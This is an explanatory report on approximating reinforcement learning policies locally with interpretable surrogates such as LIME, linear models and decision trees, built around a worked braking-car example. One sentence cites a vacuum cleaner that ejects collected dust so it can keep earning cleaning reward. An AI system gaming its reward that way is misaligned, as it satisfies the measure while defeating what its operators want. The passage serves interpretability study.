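# Approximating a reinforcement learning policy locally with simple, interpretable models

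## Policies, simple stand-in models and what "local" means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. Each action brings a numerical reward, and training shifts the agent's behaviour towards actions that bring more reward in the long run. The result is a policy, a rule that picks an action, or gives the probability of each action, in each situation. Today the policy is usually a neural network, and nobody can tell by looking at the network why it chose one action over another.

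One remedy is a surrogate, a much simpler model that people fit to the trained policy's choices and then study in its place. The surrogate may be a weighted sum of a few numbers or a short series of yes-or-no tests. It seldom matches the trained policy everywhere, so many methods aim for a match only in a limited region, such as situations close to one that somebody wants to understand. Related methods measure how much each observed quantity influenced a choice.

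### The decision problem and its parts

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) write this as (S, A, p, r, γ) in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*. S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and r(s, a, s′) is the expected reward for that step. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

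Suppose a car approaches a stop line at 10 m/s from 50 m away. Every 0.1 s, the agent either holds the car's speed or brakes. A state s = (s₁, …, sₙ) is what the agent observes at one step, and each number in it is a feature. The two features here are the speed v in m/s and the distance d to the line in m. Each step reduces d by 0.1v metres, and braking also reduces v by 0.5 m/s, a deceleration of 5 m/s². The reward is −100 if the car crosses the line and 0 otherwise.

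A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The car's policy is deterministic, so the car always takes the same action in the same state. It brakes when v²/10 + 2 ≥ d, where v²/10 is the distance the car needs to stop from speed v and 2 is a safety margin. At 10 m/s the left-hand side equals 12, so the car holds its speed for 38 decisions, starts braking 12 m from the line, and stops 2 m short of it after 20 more decisions.

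The return is the total discounted reward that the agent collects from step t onward: Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + … The value of a state is the expected return from that state if the agent follows its policy: V(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]. The Q-value is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards: Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a]. Suppose the car is moving at 10 m/s with 10.5 m left. If it brakes at once, it stops half a metre short of the line, and the Q-value of braking is 0. If it holds its speed for one more step, 9.5 m remain. The policy brakes from then on, but the car needs 10 m to stop, so it crosses the line. With γ = 1, the Q-value of holding is −100. Some agents learn only Q-values, and their policy is to take the action with the highest one.

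From here on, this report treats the braking formula as hidden inside a neural network. A user can only enter a speed and a distance and see which action the network returns. Because the reader knows the true rule, it is easy to see what each method recovers and what it misses.

### Why knowing every weight does not help

Being unable to look inside a network is less of a handicap than it sounds. Its developers can usually read every number in its file, but they learn little from them. A small network with two inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and two outputs contains 4,482 numbers. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a non-linear function, such as one that turns every negative sum into zero. Whether a given weight has any effect therefore depends on which units are active, which depends on all the features at once. The 10 and the 2 from the braking rule need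 not appear anywhere in the file.

In *ML interpretability*, Räz (2024) distinguishes linear models, whose parameters translate directly into behaviour, from deep networks, where the relation between parameters and output is not straightforward. Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2021) write in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* that people struggle to grasp a model as a whole even when only a few of its terms interact, and that networks commonly have thousands.

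Surrogates are one of several ways to explain a policy. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and sorts them by what they explain. He counts 176 works on the policy as a whole, 90 on single actions and 13 on a sequence of steps. In the first group, 88 works give the policy a readable form, and 34 of those use a surrogate, most often a decision tree (17 works). Works on single actions most often use a heat map over the image that the agent sees (32 works). Thirteen use SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an output, and three use LIME, which fits a linear model around one input. Local linear surrogates are therefore rare in this literature, although they are the simplest kind of surrogate.

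### How people read a linear model and a decision tree

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to a constant: f(x) = β + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) interprets the sign of a weight as the direction of the feature's effect on the output, and its size as the strength of that effect. Räz points out that the same change in a feature causes the same change in the output everywhere, so understanding the model in one place is enough to understand it everywhere.

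For a policy with several actions, the model computes one score per action, and the highest score wins. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print a complete policy of this kind for Mountain Car, a standard test task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. With position x and velocity u, the scores are:

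- push left: 0.969x − 30.830u + 0.575
- no push: −0.205x + 22.592u − 0.63
- push right: −0.763x + 8.237u + 0.054

When the car is near the bottom of the valley, at x = −0.5, and rolling left at u = −0.02, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, and the policy pushes left. If the car is rolling right at the same speed, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, and the policy pushes right. A pocket calculator is therefore enough to find that the policy pushes the way the car is already moving, which is a sensible way to build up a swing.

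Weights can't be compared directly, though, when features have different ranges. In the first score, the weight on velocity is about 32 times the weight on position. But velocity in this task stays between −0.07 and 0.07, while position runs from −1.2 to 0.6. Over their full ranges, velocity changes the score by about 4.3 and position by about 1.7, so velocity's effect is only about 2.5 times as large. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, warns that weights also depend on which other features the model includes. For instance, the association between vaccination and flu risk can change sign when age is added to the model.

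A decision tree chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no tests on features. For the car that must stop at the line, one tree first tests whether the distance is at most 12 m. If not, the car holds its speed. If so, the tree tests whether the speed is above 5 m/s. If it is, the car brakes. Otherwise, the car brakes only when the distance is at most 4.5 m. To explain one action, a person follows one path from the first test to the end, or leaf. As Räz describes, such a tree divides the space of possible inputs into rectangles, and here each rectangle gets one action. The true braking boundary is a curve, so the tree can only approximate it with steps, and a closer approximation takes more steps and a bigger tree.

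Size is the most common reason a readable model becomes hard to read. Lipton argues that linear models and trees are not inherently readable, because a linear model with very many features or a very deep tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He also separates the effort of reading the whole model from the effort of working out one output. For trees, the gap between the two grows quickly with depth. A tree ten tests deep can have 1,024 leaves, yet working out any one action takes at most ten tests.

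Researchers who want to quantify readability must choose what to measure. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) counts leaves. Kohler and colleagues object that counting nodes is not enough, because nobody visits all of them to find one action. They rewrite each policy as a plain program and measure its running time per action and its size in bytes. Trees are more readable than neural networks by running time, but a network can be more readable by size than a tree with a similar number of parameters. Both measures are only stand-ins for human effort, but the difference between them matters because a leaf count suits someone who must approve the whole policy, while path length suits someone asking about one decision.

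Features with no clear meaning make a surrogate as hard to interpret as excessive size does, and pruning does not fix this. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) gives a linear surrogate for an agent that plays the maze game Ms. Pac-Man. It has a constant and eight weights, including −0.0083 on x₅ and 0.00129 on x₁₁. The formula is easy to calculate, but a reader cannot tell from it whether x₅ relates to a ghost, a pellet or a wall. The Atari surrogates in *ReShap* (2026), by Qian, Guo and Zhao, have the same problem because they use 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen. Such features do not fit Lipton's notion of a model with intelligible parts. One way to avoid the problem is to start with meaningful features, as Kohler and colleagues did in their Atari experiments by using versions of the games that describe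 the screen as a set of objects instead of pixels.

### Explaining a finished policy or training a readable one

A surrogate helps explain a policy that somebody has already trained. The alternative is to train a readable policy from the start, and Saulières counts more works of that kind (54) than surrogates (34). The method in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, trains a decision tree without imitating a network. It starts with a single leaf in which every action is equally likely, refines the tree on batches of the agent's experience, and finally rounds the leaves so that each gives a single action.

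Cynthia Rudin argues for this route in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, and says simple models often do about as well as complex ones when the data come as meaningful features. For control tasks the evidence is mixed. Kohler and colleagues found fairly readable policies that solve the game Pong, which has 20 features in their version, and a simulated running robot with 17, but none that solved Seaquest, a game with 180. No type of model was best on every task. A small neural network had the best balance between reward and readability on a lunar landing task, and a tree did on Pong. They made all these policies by imitating trained networks, so direct training might give different results. If a company already runs a network, a readable policy trained separately is no evidence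 about what that network does.

### Everywhere or locally

A global surrogate should match the original policy in every state that matters, while a local surrogate need only match it in a stated region. (Some of the surveys that Saulières discusses instead call any explanation of a single action "local".) Within a limited region, a very simple model can be accurate. For example, the car that must stop at the line could follow the rule "brake when d ≤ 2v − 8". Between 9 and 11 m/s, the rule's braking point is within 0.1 m of the true one. But at 5 m/s, a car following the rule brakes only 2 m from the line and needs 2.5 m to stop, so the rule would be dangerous as a global surrogate.

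Fitting a local surrogate requires choosing a neighbourhood, the set of weighted states on which the surrogate is fitted. One option is to take states with feature values close to those of the state in question, usually by changing its features slightly at random. Mern and colleagues object that this wastes the surrogate's limited capacity on states that may never occur, and they prefer states that the agent can reach from its current one. *SPOTting the Future* (2026) takes a similar approach, growing a tree from the current state by sampling the policy's actions. Both methods produce a tree of futures whose nodes are successive actions, unlike a decision tree, whose nodes are tests.

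The two kinds of neighbourhood can give different explanations of the same policy. Starting from 50 m at 10 m/s, the car can follow only one track, and the single test "is the distance at most 12 m?" reproduces all 58 of its decisions without using speed. When both features are varied slightly around the state where braking begins, speed matters a good deal. Each explanation is correct for its own states. The reachable states are suited to predicting what the car will do next, so the objection of Mern and colleagues holds for that purpose. It is weaker for explaining what would have changed the decision, because the one-test surrogate would brake at 12 m for a car arriving at 6 m/s, while the original policy would let that car roll on to 5.6 m.

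Some methods combine many local models into a global surrogate. *ORCAID* (2026) divides the state space into regions, fits a linear model in each, and turns the result into rules that together cover the whole space. More regions reduce the error but lengthen the list of rules, so the method balances the error against the number of parameters.

### Explaining the policy or replacing it

A surrogate can also choose the agent's actions in place of the original policy. Mern and colleagues try this with their trees of futures. The agent then keeps to one of the branches, and an operator can see the possible courses of action in advance. Kohler and colleagues routinely run their surrogates in place of the network and score them by the reward they collect.

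A surrogate used as an explanation needs fidelity, a close match between its actions and those of the original policy on a stated set of states, while one used as a replacement needs a high return. Qian and colleagues report both figures for their surrogates, which is useful because neither guarantees the other. Suppose a surrogate for the car brakes whenever the distance is 20 m or less. From the usual start, it stops 10 m short of the line and earns the same return as the original policy, but as an explanation it is wrong about where braking begins and leaves out speed. Conversely, a surrogate that agrees with the original in almost every state can drive badly, because one early mistake may take it into states outside the data used to fit it.

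## How explaining a sequence of decisions differs from explaining one prediction

LIME, SHAP and many other explanation methods began as tools for classifiers. A classifier labels an input, such as a loan application, and the label doesn't affect the next application. A policy also turns an input into an output, but its action helps determine the next state it faces. *From Features to Actions* (2026) contrasts a fixed mapping y = f(x), whose outputs people judge one at a time, with a trajectory of states, actions and observations, which succeeds or fails as a whole. The paper is about AI agents that call software tools, but the contrast applies equally to a car that must stop before a line.

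### Actions decide which states come next

The simplest way to build a surrogate is to record the states the original policy visits and the actions it takes there, then train a simple model to predict those actions. Imitation learning researchers, who study how to copy demonstrated behaviour, call this behaviour cloning. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that a model's test inputs come from the same distribution as its training inputs. Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that a copied policy breaks this assumption, because its actions affect which states it is tested on.

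The table compares the car's surrogate, "brake if d ≤ 9", with the original policy on the 58 states of the original policy's run. During braking, the distance left is always 2 + v²/10.

| Decision | Speed (m/s) | Distance left (m) | Original policy | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–38 | 10 | 50 down to 13 | hold | hold |
| 39 | 10 | 12 | brake | hold |
| 40 | 9.5 | 11.025 | brake | hold |
| 41 | 9 | 10.1 | brake | hold |
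| 42 | 8.5 | 9.225 | brake | hold |
| 43–58 | 8 down to 0.5 | 8.4 down to 2.025 | brake | brake |

The two agree on 38 + 16 = 54 of the 58 states, or 93%. But when the surrogate controls the car, the surrogate keeps it at 10 m/s until 9 m remain, and the car needs 10 m to stop. At the line, v² = 10² − 2 × 5 × 9 = 10, so the car crosses at √10, or about 3.2 m/s, and the return is −100. In 16 of the 55 decisions in the surrogate's run, the car is in a state that never occurred in the original run, such as 10 m/s with 9 m left.

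The same problem appears when someone uses the surrogate to predict several steps ahead, even if they only want to understand the original policy and never give the surrogate control. This happens because each predicted action determines the state for the next prediction. A person working through this rule by hand would predict that the car crosses the line, when it actually stops 2 m short.

### How small errors compound

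Ross and Bagnell showed that the expected extra cost can grow with the square of the episode's length. To see why, let an episode last T steps and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let εₜ be the chance that the surrogate disagrees with the original policy in the states that the original policy meets at step t, and let ε be the average of these chances over the episode. Until their first disagreement, the two policies produce the same runs, so the chance that the first disagreement comes at step t is at most εₜ. In the worst case the surrogate never recovers. It then pays 1 on each of the remaining T − t + 1 steps, where the original policy would have paid nothing. Adding this up over all steps gives:

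extra cost ≤ Σₜ εₜ(T − t + 1) ≤ T Σₜ εₜ = T²ε

Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the error rate is 0.1% at every step. The first sum is 0.001 × 5,050, or about 5, and T²ε is 10. A classifier with the same error rate would make 0.1 mistakes on average over 100 separate inputs. Doubling the number of steps and inputs doubles the classifier's expected mistakes but roughly quadruples the first sum, to about 20.

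Some tasks are this bad. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction task in which each output becomes the input for the next prediction. With the numbers above, the paper's formula for this task gives about 4.7 expected mistakes. The paper also cites an imitation task in which the extra cost reaches T²ε if the original policy has zero cost. This can happen when all the errors fall on the first step, so that the surrogate goes wrong immediately with probability εT and then incurs a cost of 1 on every step.

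The bound is uninformative once ε exceeds 1/T, because an episode's total cost can't exceed T. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) therefore writes it as min{H, εH²}, where H is the episode length. For 58 steps the threshold is 1.7%, far below the 6.9% error rate of the car's surrogate. Quadratic growth also requires a cost that can recur. The car incurs its penalty at most once, so its expected loss is at most 100 times the chance of any disagreement, and therefore at most 100Tε.

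How much the errors compound also depends on whether the agent can recover. Suppose that taking one wrong action and then following the original policy lowers the total reward by at most u. Ross and colleagues prove that the surrogate's total reward is then at most uTε lower than the original policy's, where ε is now the surrogate's error rate on the states it visits itself. u is small for a car that drifts in its lane but can steer back within a few steps. When mistakes are irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. This result is one motivation for DAgger, a method that collects the original policy's actions in states the surrogate has reached.

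Later work found that errors in behaviour cloning do not always compound so badly. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a copy for giving a low probability to the action that the original policy took. If the original policy is deterministic and uses the same rule at every step, the amount of data needed grows only linearly with episode length, even when the agent can lose reward at every step. In the paper's tests on a simulated walker and the Atari game BeamRider, the copy's shortfall did not grow with episode length. However, the main analysis assumes that the class of candidate models contains the original policy. This is rarely true when the surrogate is deliberately small. For example, no decision tree matches the car's curved braking boundary exactly.

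*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury et al., 2025) studies learners that cannot copy the original policy everywhere. More data or computation does not remove the resulting errors, and the learner has to interact with the environment to find out which of them do serious harm. Training only on states the original visits can also waste effort. For example, a humanoid robot may be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point but unable to get there. The paper therefore recommends adding states that good policies within the learner's abilities would reach.

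Continuous actions, such as choosing how hard to brake, can make compounding errors much worse. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that in some tasks, a copy's error when it controls the system exceeds its error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with episode length. This can happen even if the system itself damps disturbances. For example, an error that grew by 10% per step would be about 250 times as large after 58 steps. The result covers smooth, deterministic copies, including linear surrogates. It does not cover decision trees, whose output jumps from one leaf to the next, but this doesn't show that trees do better. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that simple cloning can work well if the demonstrations are spread out enough.

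### The reason for an action often lies in the future

Speed and distance are enough to calculate what the car will do, but they only partly explain why. At 10 m/s with 12 m left, braking and holding both give an immediate reward of 0. Braking is better because it avoids a penalty that would otherwise come about 12 steps later. A linear surrogate fitted around this state would show that a shorter distance favours braking, but its weights would not refer to the line or the penalty.

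In *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Huber (2024) names linked actions and delayed rewards as one of the main difficulties in explaining agents. He recalls a drive in his father's new car, which could read traffic signs and adjust its speed. The car suddenly slowed far more than seemed necessary, and the two could not tell whether the system had misread a sign, the cruise control had malfunctioned, or they had missed a real sign. Highlighting the part of the camera image that triggered the slowdown might have answered that question. To judge whether slowing down was useful, they would also have needed to know what would have happened if the car had not slowed.

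*Causal Explanations Over Time* (2025) calls reasons of this kind anticipatory and adds them to explanations based on past causes. In one example, a game character collects a power-up and then collides with an enemy before heading for the goal. The detour to the power-up is hard to understand without the later collision.

A policy's choice of action can also depend on more than one kind of future outcome. *xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) estimates two quantities for each action of a trained policy, the future task reward (Q_task) and the future cost of breaking safety constraints (Q_risk). If the car also earned a reward for arriving quickly, a single Q-value would combine speed and safety, but separate values would show whether braking was better for speed or for safety.

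### Mistakes differ greatly in cost

None of the surrogate's four disagreements in the table would do harm alone. If the car holds its speed for one extra step with 12 m left, 11 m remain, and the original policy can still stop it 1 m short of the line. The 2 m safety margin is also large enough for a single error in any of the other three states. But when the surrogate is in control, it makes three errors in a row. Holding at 12 m and 11 m uses up the margin, and after holding at 10 m, the car can no longer stop in time. The Q-value of holding is therefore 0 in the first two states and −100 in the third.

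On its own run, the surrogate agrees with the original policy in 52 of 55 states (95%), so even a fidelity score that accounts for the surrogate's own states would look reassuring here. By contrast, the surrogate "brake if d ≤ 20" stops safely but agrees with the original on only 50 of the 58 states in the table (86%). Some fitting methods weight each error by how much it worsens the outcome, but they also need the right states. On the original policy's 58 states, every such weight would be 0, because no single wrong action there leads to a crossing.

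In a critical state, a wrong action greatly reduces the return. Shefin and colleagues instead use safety-critical states, in which the policy chooses an action whose Q_risk exceeds a threshold. When the car is travelling at 10 m/s with 10 m left before the line, the original policy brakes and stops in time, so the state is critical but not safety-critical. With 9 m left, the car will cross the line whatever it does, so the state is safety-critical but not critical, because no action is worse than another. Critical states are more useful for deciding where a surrogate must be accurate, and safety-critical states for finding where the policy itself is in danger. Shefin and colleagues used safety-critical states to plan attacks on a trained agent, and at an attack rate of 50% its safety fell by about 72%.

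### People ask several kinds of question

In *Why? Why not? When?*, Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2022) consulted three researchers and reviewed earlier work, then built an interface for questioning an agent. They cite a finding that people most often ask intelligent systems "why?" and "why not?". They added "when?", meaning under what conditions the agent generally takes an action. People may also ask what would have to change for the agent to act differently now, and what it will do next.

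For the car at 10 m/s with 12 m left, these questions have quite different answers:

- Why brake? The braking distance plus the margin is 10 + 2 = 12 m, which is all the distance left.
- Why not hold? One more step at this speed would halve the final gap to the line, and three more would make the car cross it.
- When would it hold instead? It would hold if the line were further away or the car were slower.
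- What comes next? The car brakes for 20 steps and stops 2 m short.

A surrogate that is accurate near this state is enough to answer the first and third questions. The second also requires knowing the consequences of an action the policy did not take, and the fourth requires a way to predict how the car moves, as in a tree of futures.

A counterfactual explanation answers the question "what would have to change?" In *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) describe how a program finds one for a classifier by searching for an input that is as similar as possible to the original but produces a different output. A rejected loan applicant might learn which details to change before applying again. Gajcin and Dusparic argue that this definition does not carry over directly to agents, which act in sequence and have goals and plans. The car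 shows one difficulty. It would hold if the line were 1 m further away, but a car moving forward cannot gain distance. It would also hold if it had arrived more slowly, which an earlier action could have brought about.

Counterfactual methods for agents are still at an early stage. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) reports that researchers have so far applied them only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games.

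### There is usually no correct label for an action

In supervised learning, each training example comes with a correct answer, so people can check whether the model was right and whether an explanation matches the model. A reinforcement learning agent learns from rewards instead, as Gajcin and Dusparic note. Often several actions are equally good. For example, with 50 m left, the car can brake for one step or hold its speed and earn the same return.

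The labels in a surrogate's training data are the original policy's own actions. They are the right standard for fidelity, since the surrogate is meant to reproduce what the policy does, including its mistakes, but they cannot be used to judge whether an action was good. A surrogate may match a bad policy perfectly, or it may disagree with the original policy in a state where the surrogate's action is better.

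A high return does not prove that an action was right, because the reward may not express what people want. Gajcin and Dusparic mention a vacuum cleaner that ejects dust it has collected so that it can keep cleaning. An explanation should reveal why it does this, even though the action is correct according to the reward. Huber similarly notes that a strategy can be optimal for its reward and still differ from what people expect.

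### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Someone who asks "Why did the agent do that?" may want any of several things explained. Beechey and colleagues separate them into behaviour, outcomes and predictions. Behaviour is the agent's choice of action. An outcome is a consequence of that choice, such as the expected return. A prediction is an estimate of an outcome, made by the agent or an outside observer.

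Their example is a car that follows road signs through two junctions. The first sign points right and gives 10 miles, and the second points left and gives 2 miles. Every action costs 1 point, and reaching the destination earns 10. At the first junction, both turns lead to the destination by equally long routes. At the second, a wrong turn takes the car off the map and ends the episode. The table shows how each quantity changes when the sign's information becomes available.

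| Quantity | First junction: without sign → with sign | Second junction: without sign → with sign |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of the turn taken | 0.5 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 |
| Outcome: expected return | 8 → 8 | 4 → 9 |
| Prediction: estimated return | 8.5 → 8 | 8.5 → 9 |

The first sign determines which way the car turns but does not affect its return. The second sign affects both, since a car turning at random would earn 9 or −1 with equal probability, an average of 4. Explaining the prediction keeps the car's behaviour fixed and changes only the observer's information. An observer who cannot see the sign estimates 8.5, the average over the two junctions, while one who can see it knows which junction the car has reached. Beechey and colleagues use Shapley values to divide each change between the sign's direction and distance, which receive equal shares here.

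Outcomes and predictions are easy to confuse because both concern the return. In Tic-Tac-Toe against a perfect opponent, an agent that plays perfectly always draws, so no square on the board helps to predict its return. Yet when the opponent threatens to complete a line, the opponent's two marks strongly influence the outcome, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block.

The same feature can even contribute positively to an agent's choice and negatively to its predicted return. Beechey and colleagues also study a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, in which codes are two letters long and use only A and B. The agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the right place, which leaves AB and BA. This clue makes a large positive contribution to the next guess and to its outcome, but it lowers the predicted return because a clue of zero would have left only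 one possible code.

Speed and distance clearly affect the behaviour of the car that must stop at the line, but an observer needs neither to predict the return, which is 0 from every state on the normal run. Their contribution to the outcome, as Beechey and colleagues define it, is also 0 in all 58 states. This is because the calculation hides features in only one state at a time and lets the original policy act normally everywhere else, and the safety margin covers any single mistake. The result is correct under that definition, but it does not mean that the car could ignore its distance from the line.

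### When ordinary classification is enough

Classifier methods can still be useful for agents despite these differences. A policy is a function from states to actions, so a person can treat the state as an input and the chosen action as its label. For example, Mishra and colleagues list the states with the policy's action in each, train a decision tree on the pairs, and explain an action by its path through the tree.

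A local surrogate is enough to explain which observed features led to one action if it is accurate in that state and in any similar states the explanation mentions. The policy must also depend only on the current state, because an agent with memory may act on something it observed earlier. If an inspector asks why the car braked at 10 m/s with 12 m left, the local rule "brake when d ≤ 2v − 8" is a good answer. For that question, it doesn't matter that the rule fails at 5 m/s or that errors can compound over a sequence of decisions.

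If the inspector also asks whether braking was necessary, the rule is not enough to answer this, and someone has to work out what would have happened without braking. Predicting a whole run also requires more than accuracy in one state, but it does not always require a special method. In a task with few enough states to list, a tree can sometimes match the original policy in all of them. There are then no errors to compound, because the agent can never reach a state where the tree and the policy disagree.

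## Fitting a linear model around one state

The rule "brake when d ≤ 2v − 8" is a good local surrogate for the car's policy near 10 m/s, but it comes from the braking formula. A user who can only query the network cannot see that formula and has to estimate such a rule from the network's outputs. The best-known method for this is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced it to explain a single prediction of any classifier by fitting a simple model around that prediction. LIME is "model-agnostic" because it needs only the classifier's outputs, not its weights.

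Researchers have since used LIME on trained agents. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) mentions a policy that docks an unmanned vessel. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) applied LIME to game screens, using three ways of dividing the screen into patches. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) uses LIME to explain a policy's choices and mines rules from the policy.

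### The procedure and its objective

Applied to a policy, LIME has six steps:

1. Choose a state s and a number f to explain, such as the probability of braking.
2. Generate nearby states z by changing the features of s at random.
3. Query the policy in each of these states to get f(z).
4. Give each sample a weight that shrinks with its distance from s.
5. Fit a linear model g to the weighted samples, using only a few features.
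6. Read the model's coefficients as the influence of each feature near s.

The fitted model is the one that minimises

Σ_z k(s, z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

over all models g in a chosen class G. Here G contains only linear models. The squared term is the surrogate's error on one sample, and k(s, z) is the sample's closeness weight. (Ribeiro and colleagues write it as π, which is easy to confuse with a policy.) The usual formula is k(s, z) = exp(−D(s, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance measure and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. With σ = 1, a sample at distance 1 gets a weight of 0.37, and one at distance 3 gets about 0.0001.

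Ω(g) penalises the model's complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero if the model uses at most K features and to infinity otherwise. Searching through every set of K features would take too long, so they first run Lasso, a regression that penalises the sum of the absolute weights and so pushes many of them to exactly zero. They keep the K features Lasso selects and refit the weights by ordinary least squares.

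For images, the surrogate takes a simplified input with a 1 for each visible patch of the picture and a 0 for each patch that is greyed out. The samples are copies of the picture with some patches greyed out. A policy that observes a few meaningful numbers does not need this simplification.

### The car's local weights

Suppose the network reveals the score that it compares with zero, v²/10 + 2 − d, as well as the action. It brakes when the score is zero or more. A car that starts 50.5 m from the line at 10 m/s begins braking with 11.5 m left. Ten decisions later it is moving at 5 m/s with 4 m left. The score is 0.5 in both states, but the local weights differ:

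| State | Score | Weight of speed | Weight of distance | Local surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s, 11.5 m left | 0.5 | +2 | −1 | 2v − 8 − d |
| 5 m/s, 4 m left | 0.5 | +1 | −1 | v − 0.5 − d |

The weights are the score's rates of change, v/5 for speed and −1 for distance. At 10 m/s, an extra 0.1 m/s raises the score as much as being 0.2 m closer to the line. At 5 m/s, the same increase raises the score half as much, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. Setting the score in the first row to zero gives the rule d = 2v − 8 again.

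To see how far such a surrogate can be trusted, let the speed differ from v₀ by δ. Then

(v₀ + δ)²/10 = v₀²/10 + (v₀/5)δ + 0.1δ².

The linear model reproduces everything except the last term, so its error is 0.1δ², which is 0.1 for a difference of 1 m/s and 2.5 for 5 m/s. The omitted term is never negative, so the model always underestimates the score and brakes too late. Changes in distance add no error because the score is linear in d. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) gives the general rule that a linear surrogate's error grows with the squared radius of the neighbourhood times the curvature of the function.

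As in the Mountain Car policy, the features have different ranges, so comparing their weights directly is misleading. At 10 m/s, speed's weight in the table is twice the size of distance's, but over its full range speed changes the first surrogate's score by 20, while distance changes it by 50. In *bLIMEy*, Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) therefore recommend putting all features on the same scale before fitting, and add that weights measure importance properly only if the features are reasonably independent.

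### Choosing the output to explain

Many policies do not provide a convenient score. Ribeiro and colleagues let f be a probability or a yes-or-no indicator, and when there are several classes, they explain each one separately. For an agent, f could also be the difference between the Q-values of two actions. These choices of f can give very different explanations of the same decision.

Suppose the network converts the score into a braking probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)). In both states the probability is 0.62. At 10 m/s the weights become +0.47 and −0.24, smaller than before but in the same ratio. If the network first multiplies the score by 10, the probability is 0.993 and the weights fall to +0.13 and −0.07. A very confident policy can therefore produce small weights even when the features matter just as much.

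If the linear model is fitted only to action labels, both weights can be zero. For example, if the samples cover speeds within 0.1 m/s of 10 m/s and distances within 0.2 m of 11.5 m, the lowest score is 9.801 + 2 − 11.7 = 0.101, at 9.9 m/s and 11.7 m. Every score is above zero, so every sample has the label "brake", and a constant fits these labels perfectly. Sokol and colleagues make the general point that a surrogate is meaningful only if its samples include more than one class, or at least clearly different probabilities.

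Q-values don't help here either. If the car holds its speed for one more step at 10 m/s with 11.5 m left, it can still stop half a metre short of the line. Braking and holding both have a Q-value of 0 throughout the small neighbourhood. The difference between them jumps to 100 only when the distance falls below 11 m, and returns to 0 below 10 m, where the car will cross the line whatever it does. A Q-value difference is useful for finding which features make a mistake harmful, but it may not explain why the policy acts as it does.

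### How wide the neighbourhood should be

Widening the neighbourhood brings some "hold" samples into the fit. The next table shows the weights from a linear fit to the labels around 10 m/s and 11.5 m, counting "brake" as 1 and "hold" as 0. Speed and distance are independent and normally distributed, and the spread is the standard deviation of each, in m/s and m. The figures assume a very large number of equally weighted samples.

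| Spread | Share of "hold" samples | Weight of speed | Weight of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | under 0.001% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 1% | +0.28 | −0.14 |
| 0.5 | 32% | +0.64 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 45% | +0.18 | −0.09 |

A fit to the score would give weights of +2 and −1 in every row. When the model is fitted to labels, the ratio stays close to 2 to 1 once there are enough "hold" samples, but the size of the weights rises and then falls. Only the ratio is informative about the policy. Comparing the size of a weight in two states would mostly measure how far each state is from the braking boundary.

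Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) say in *Explaining the Explainer* that the width is hard to tune, because a simple model has to fit the whole function if the width is too large, and the fit is just a constant if it is too small. They prove that when the original model is linear, LIME's average coefficients are proportional to the model's true rates of change. But they also show that changing a parameter can make an important feature disappear from the explanation.

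In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when LIME becomes too local. They explained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, trained to classify wines. At LIME's default width of 0.75, the explanation of one wine was an ordinary list of weights. At a width of 100 the features ranked differently, and at 0.1 all the weights were zero. The zeros are surprising, because a smaller region should be easier to approximate.

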